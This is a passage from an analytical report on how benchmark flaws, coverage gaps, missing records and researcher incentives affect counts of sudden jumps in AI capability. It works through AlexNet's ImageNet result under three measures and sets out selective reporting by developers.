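The sample favours benchmarks that remain in use. Most came from the evaluation reports of major AI developers, and each of these had to appear in at least five reports. The researchers excluded benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards. One of these was BIG-bench, the collection behind the most discussed jumps in performance as model size increases. It no longer has the up-to-date results that a new count would need.

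Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 have documented flaws, such as wrong answers or questions that also appear in training data. These flaws can make scores rise when models haven't improved, or level off when they have. For example, OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct programs.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators replace questions regularly. Dynabench does this by continually collecting new questions written to make current models fail. Replacing questions keeps a test useful for comparing current systems, but it makes record curves harder to interpret because scores from different years no longer come from the same questions. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath, described earlier, caused the same problem. To measure a jump across such a change, somebody would have to run the older systems on the new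 questions too.

### Work that nobody has turned into a test

Some of the largest gaps are abilities that no benchmark measures. The Vienna group compared the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to help with against the available medical benchmarks. Ott and colleagues report that the most urgently needed tasks, such as help with documentation and administration, had no benchmarks. An AI system could therefore have become much better at writing up patient visits without changing any record curve.

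The study covered one profession, but Ott and colleagues think other fields probably have similar gaps. Researchers often build benchmarks from data that are easy to obtain, such as medical exam questions, which have an official answer key. Clinical notes are harder to use because they are private and doctors may disagree about what makes a good one.

Tasks whose answers a computer can check are also more likely to be included. Much of Epoch's collection consists of mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. A person or, increasingly, another AI model has to judge the quality of a long report or a piece of advice. Akhtar and colleagues found that leaderboards for the same benchmark may give the judging model different instructions, which makes their scores hard to combine. The collections therefore contain much less evidence about progress on tasks that need this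 kind of judgement.

The collections also cover English better than other languages. Of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study, 44 are only in English, even though the researchers searched for multilingual ones to fill gaps. Akhtar and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to do best in the languages that make up most of their training data. Performance that jumps on an English test may therefore improve later, or more gradually, in a language with less training text.

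The counts include almost no robotics results. Ott and colleagues analysed only language and vision, BIG-bench tests language models, and the ECI combines tests that run on a computer. A robotics benchmark is harder to share than a file of questions. Two laboratories that want comparable scores for folding laundry need similar robots and laundry, and each attempt takes time. Simulations avoid much of this difficulty, but success in simulation does not guarantee success with a physical robot.

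The collections also miss specialised programs. AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a sudden advance, yet it could not have appeared in any of the four later counts. Ott and colleagues and BIG-bench leave out Go for the same reason as robotics. Erdil and Sevilla's model can't use Go ratings because it requires percentages. The ECI needs scores on a range of benchmarks, so it can't include a program that does only one thing, however large the advance.

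The EFF's broader list had room for such programs, but most of its safety headings were empty.

Finally, public collections can't include models that companies keep to themselves. A company may train and test several versers before it releases one. If four internal versions each gained ten points over the one before and the company released only the last, the public record would show a single step of 40 points. The date of that step would also be the release date, which could be months after the company first had the ability. Epoch can run its own tests on a model once it has access, but these reveal little about earlier versions.

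## How the definition of a jump and the gaps in the data change the count

The counts so far range from one step in 50 to almost a third of all tasks, but they don't all measure the same thing. The table lists them alongside Katja Grace's history of technology.

| Collection and study | Series | Arranged by | What counts as a jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trends, Grace | 38 trends | Date | A lead of more than 100 years over a clear trend | 12 trends (32%); 1.4% of new data points |
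| EFF tables, Eckersley and Nasser | 135 metrics | Date | No definition | No count |
| Papers With Code, Ott and colleagues | 1,079 curves | Date | A long flat stretch, then a steep rise | 241 curves (22%) |
| Papers With Code, Erdil and Sevilla | 1,552 steps on 435 benchmarks | Order of records | A step ten times larger than recent ones | About 1 step in 50 |
| BIG-bench, Srivastava and colleagues | 204 tasks | Model size | A leap at some threshold size | About 5% of tasks |
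| BIG-bench, Wei and colleagues | 210 tasks | Model size | Scores near chance, then well above it | 67 tasks (32%) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI | 1 index | Date | A gap between the trend lines for reasoning models and other models | One jump of 4.7 points, plus a faster pace |

Two of the results are both 32 per cent by coincidence, and they measure jumps that have little in common. One is the share of technologies that once jumped a century ahead of their trend, and the other is the share of language tasks that small models fail and large ones pass.

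The 1.4 per cent of data points and the 1 step in 50 are also similar, and this time the unit is the same, but the jumps they count differ in size. If a benchmark gets a new record every four months, a step ten times the usual size makes 40 months of progress in four. That puts it three years ahead of trend, whereas Grace's large jumps are at least a hundred years ahead.

The two Papers With Code results differ less than they seem to, because 22 per cent is a share of curves and 1 in 50 is a share of steps. If 1 in 50 steps is a tenfold leap, a benchmark with twelve steps has a 22 per cent chance of at least one. But Erdil and Sevilla's longest series had only 13 steps, so most of the 241 late bursts are probably not single tenfold leaps.

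AI Impacts might not count some of those bursts as jumps, because it subtracts the time since the last record when calculating the lead. If nothing happens for decades and then all the progress expected in those decades arrives at once, the lead is zero. The rescaled curve would be flat and then steep, which Ott and colleagues call stagnation followed by a burst.

The two BIG-bench results come from nearly the same tasks, so they can be compared with each other but not with the counts over time. The Epoch index is a single series, so it can't show how frequent jumps are.

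### AlexNet by three yardsticks

The effect of the definition is easiest to see with AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and is often cited as a breakthrough. Programs in this contest got five guesses per photograph. In Eckersley and Nasser's tables, the best error rate fell from 28.19 per cent in August 2010 to 25.77 in October 2011, 16.42 with AlexNet in October 2012 and 2.25 in July 2017.

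The years ahead of a straight-line trend come to 3.5:

old rate = (28.19 − 25.77) / 1.15 years = 2.1 points a year

AlexNet's step = 25.77 − 16.42 = 9.35 points, or 4.45 years of progress

lead = 4.45 − 0.97 years since the last record = 3.5 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at 3 years of progress, the result of treating the contests as exactly a year apart. It also gives 4 years if the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line, and 6 years if the reciprocal of the error rate rises in a straight line. The researchers thought these two scales more plausible than the raw error rate, because cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. All three figures are below their ten-year threshold for even a moderate jump, so AlexNet does not count as one.

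A ten-year lead in October 2012 would have been very hard to achieve. On the straight line, it required an error rate of about 2.7 per cent, and no result in the table was that low until 2017. A program that made no mistakes would have been about 11 years ahead.

The trend behind these figures rests on two data points, the minimum that AI Impacts accepts. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit can't show how well the line describes earlier progress, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is entirely ambiguous. The lead also depends heavily on the 2011 result, even if AlexNet's own result stays the same. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, AlexNet would have been only 1.8 years ahead. If it had been one percentage point higher, the lead would have been 7.4 years, and at 27.1 per cent it would have been more than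 ten years.

Relative improvement gives a different impression:

r = 9.35 / (28.19 − 2.25) = 0.36

AlexNet accounts for 36 per cent of seven years of recorded progress, the largest share of the eight steps. But if the same total were split at seven random points, the largest of the eight steps would average 34 per cent. The same calculation would have given AlexNet 79 per cent at the end of 2012 and 57 per cent a year later.

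The share also depends on the scale. The next table gives it in percentage points and in log-odds, the scale that Erdil and Sevilla use.

| Date | Lowest error so far | Share of gain in points | Share of gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| Oct 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 4% |
| Oct 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | 20% |
| Nov 2013 | 11.7% | 18% | 14% |
| Aug 2014 | 7.4% | 17% | 18% |
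| Apr 2015 (withdrawn) | 4.6% | 11% | 18% |
| Dec 2015 | 3.6% | 4% | 9% |
| Sep 2016 | 3.0% | 2% | 6% |
| Jul 2017 | 2.3% | 3% | 10% |

AlexNet's step is twice as large as any other when measured in points, but only a little larger than the steps of August 2014 and April 2015 when measured in log-odds.

For the third yardstick, the statistical model, AlexNet's step is 0.569 in log-odds and the typical second step on a benchmark is 0.143. AlexNet's is therefore four times the typical size, well short of tenfold. To find out how unusual that is, take the natural logarithm of the ratio and divide it by the model's spread:

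ln(0.569 / 0.143) / √(1.1615 + 0.203) = 1.38 / 1.17 = 1.2 standard deviations

The variance of the noise is 1.1615, and the variance between benchmarks is 0.203. Counting both, about one second step in eight should be at least as large as AlexNet's, or about 30 among the 254 benchmarks used to fit the model. Counting only the noise puts AlexNet's second step at 1.3 standard deviations, a size that one in ten should reach or exceed.

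By these measures, AlexNet was a large step but not an extreme outlier. The progress that followed was at least as unusual. From October 2012 to August 2014, the error rate fell by 4.9 percentage points a year, more than twice the earlier rate, and by the end of that period the record was almost six years ahead of the earlier trend. A count of large single steps would leave out this acceleration.

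A count could also leave out AlexNet. Relative improvement is undefined for the first result on a record curve, because there is no earlier result to subtract. If a leaderboard began in October 2012, AlexNet would be its first result, and the curve after it would look fairly steady.

### What missing results do

By one estimate, Papers With Code had only about a third of the papers that set records. The nine CIFAR-10 records in the EFF tables can be used to test how such a gap changes a curve. Keeping every third record leaves three, and there are three ways to do it.

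| Records kept | Scores (%) | Largest step's share | Dates of the largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 80.0 to 96.53 | 53% | Jul 2011 to Jun 2012 |
| 1st, 4th, 7th | 80.0, 90.68, 93.72 | 78% | Jul 2011 to Jun 2013 |
| 2nd, 5th, 8th | 88.79, 91.2, 95.59 | 65% | Apr 2014 to Feb 2015 |
| 3rd, 6th, 9th | 90.5, 91.78, 96.53 | 79% | Jul 2014 to Feb 2015 |

The share rises in all three cases, and in two of them the supposed jump moves to a different part of the curve. Part of the rise in the first case comes from dropping the end of the series. Keeping the last record as well as the 1st, 4th and 7th lowers the share from 78 to 65 per cent.

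These larger shares are weaker evidence of a jump. With only two steps, the larger one always makes up at least half of the gain. If a gain is split at random into two steps, the larger one makes up 78 per cent or more in 44 per cent of cases. If it is split at random into eight, the largest reaches the original 53 per cent in 4 per cent of cases. Anyone who counts every step above a fixed share, without adjusting for the number of steps, will find more jumps in a collection with more gaps.

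Gaps in the data also affect which benchmarks are counted. If a third of all records reach the site, a benchmark needs about 15 records in total before we can expect it to pass the five-entry filter that Ott and colleagues used.

Missing results can make progress look either more or less sudden. The 53 per cent step on CIFAR-10 came from MCDNN's result of June 2012. If that result were missing from the data, two weaker results from other teams in the following weeks, 82.2 and 84.4 per cent, would count as records. The largest step would then be the one from 84.4 to 90.5, with 37 per cent of the gain.

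According to AI Impacts, every team in the 2012 contest except AlexNet's got at least 25 per cent of the images wrong. Without AlexNet's entry, the record error rate would have barely changed until November 2013 and then dropped by more than 13 percentage points, so the jump would have been larger and appeared a year later.

Removing the 2011 ImageNet result instead has a different effect on each measure. AlexNet's relative improvement rises from 36 to 45 per cent. Its lead over the trend can no longer be calculated, because only one earlier point is left. Its jump becomes less remarkable under the statistical model, with a probability of about one in six instead of one in eight, because it is now the first step in the series and first steps are typically larger.

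A single doubtful entry can change which step is the largest. Eckersley and Nasser label the April 2015 ImageNet result "withdrawn" but keep it in the table. Without that entry, the fall in error from 7.4 per cent in August 2014 to 3.6 per cent in December 2015 becomes one step of 0.77 in log-odds, which is larger than AlexNet's 0.57. The largest jump on this scale would then belong to Microsoft's ResNet, a much deeper network that set the December 2015 record.

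When researchers at AI Impacts gathered data themselves, they could search hardest just before an apparent jump, where a gap would matter most. They also excluded a point if they suspected that earlier records were missing. Nobody can do this by hand for a thousand curves. But one of their rules made gradual rises look like single late steps. If they knew only that some progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they entered it all in 2015.

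### Stopping once the record falls

In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that record curves look smoother than the progress behind them. He noticed that the ImageNet record had followed a fairly smooth curve for years, yet he could list only about ten important causes, such as better training schedules, new network designs and more computing power. One might expect so few causes to produce a bumpier curve. He attributes part of the smoothness to the growth in computing power and part to researchers, who need to beat the record to get attention but have little reason to keep tuning once they have.

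Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network while it trains. He considers it a relatively large advance because removing it from current networks would make them perform much worse, even after retuning. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error rate only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent. If researchers stop improving their results soon after beating the record, a large advance appears in the tables as a small one, and the rest of the gain appears in later papers by other teams.

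The size of that step is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The step removed 2.4 per cent of the remaining errors, about a third of what Erdil and Sevilla's model gives as typical for a sixth step. Under the model, roughly 1 in 6 such steps would be that small or smaller, so its size needs no special explanation. Batch normalisation also makes training much faster, which an error rate doesn't measure. Greenblatt called his conclusion likely but said the post was not thorough. He also allowed for exceptions when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, as seems to have happened with ResNet.

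The EFF's ImageNet table omits the 4.94 and 4.82 results, so its record goes straight from 7.4 to the withdrawn 4.6, showing one step where there were at least three. Adding the two missing results and deleting the withdrawn one would make AlexNet's step the largest in log-odds again. So the habit that Greenblatt describes may have split one advance into several small steps, and the gaps in the table then merged some of them. There is no reason to expect these opposite distortions to cancel out.

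The people who replied to Greenblatt mostly accepted that incentives add points to a curve, but disagreed about how much follows from that. One objected to using percentages when scores are so close to the maximum. Florence, a large vision model, had passed 99 per cent with five guesses, and mislabelled test images alone would keep any program from a perfect score. Florence's more impressive result was reaching 97 per cent without training on ImageNet's own examples, which the usual record curve doesn't show. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives a 5.1 per cent error rate for the better human annotator in one comparison, so the record had already passed that level when batch normalisation arrived.

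Another reply said that ImageNet tracked the general progress of deep learning for a few years, and that most progress then happened elsewhere. If so, a smooth ImageNet curve from the later years would be weak evidence for or against sudden jumps in AI.

A third commenter agreed with the mechanism but doubted that it prevents jumps, because researchers can fill in a curve with intermediate results only if such results exist. If the last step before a human-level system is abrupt, earlier publishing habits won't make it less abrupt. This seems right, and it limits how much the argument matters for a count. An advance that could have cut errors by a tenth may appear in the data as a much smaller step, but a team that can halve the error rate has good reason to publish the full result. The incentive would therefore hide moderate jumps more often than very large ones.

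The longest reply argued that whether to expect jumps depends on how far along AI is in its development. The first few innovations in a technology tend to be abrupt and later ones modest. Early aeroplanes improved in leaps, while airliners now get slightly better each year. If human-level AI will come from a few key ideas that nobody has had yet, AI is still at an early stage and we should expect jumps. If it will come from enlarging existing systems, AI is at a late stage and improvements should be modest. The commenter also saw little difference between the incentives on benchmarks and those that will apply later, when many people will be working hard for even tiny improvements on whatever measure they care about. Greenblatt had warned against assuming this, because incentives could change a lot once much more money is at stake.

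A commenter suggested that a jump could come from a simple, powerful idea that is discovered late because nobody looked in the right place, with relativity as a possible example from physics. The commenter conceded that most fields with heavy investment do seem to find their simple ideas early. A record curve is poor evidence on this question because it includes only the ideas that people have already found.

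### Who sets the records

Record steps also depend on who is working on a benchmark. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) covers 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code, with about 2,000 results in total. It groups researchers and institutions into communities, using more than shared authorship, and examines which communities improved the record.

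Communities that lasted and combined different kinds of institutions were more likely to succeed. Ott and colleagues describe these as mostly American or Asian universities working with technology giants such as Google or Facebook. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a news item on the study, adds that communities that included such a company were more likely to succeed. A community that lasts also makes more attempts, so it would set more records even if each attempt were no better than anyone else's.

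If the same few communities set many of the records, they can use a new method on one benchmark after another, which is one reason large steps on different benchmarks may happen close together. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found that improving the record was a turning point for many members of a community, so one large step may change who works on the benchmark afterwards and how they work on it.

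They warn against extending their results beyond the benchmarks they chose, which are far from typical. Those benchmarks have about 80 results each, roughly eleven times as many as the average dataset on Papers With Code. A benchmark with seven results may have almost no community working on it, and one outside team can produce most of the recorded gain.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend looking at results below the record too, because these capture an important part of the activity. For a count of jumps, these results show how far ahead of its rivals a record was, and so whether the curve would have been smoother without it, as with MCDNN, or rougher, as with AlexNet. The researchers also recommend judging results by technical innovation and the resources used, as well as by performance. One could then distinguish a new record that took a hundred times as much computing power from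 one that came from a better idea.

According to the European Commission's news item, more careers and funding depend on a benchmark as it becomes more influential, and very quick progress may then mean that researchers have fitted their systems to the test. Such a rise in scores is a jump by all three yardsticks, although the systems may be no better at the task outside the test.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks commercial developers highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. If developers prefer to highlight the tests on which a new model gains most, collections that rely on their announcements will contain too many jumps. Suppose a developer tries each new model on 20 unrelated benchmarks, and each benchmark has a 1 in 50 chance of showing a tenfold leap. The chance of at least one such leap is 33 per cent. If the developer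 publicises only the largest gain, readers will see a leap in about a third of releases.
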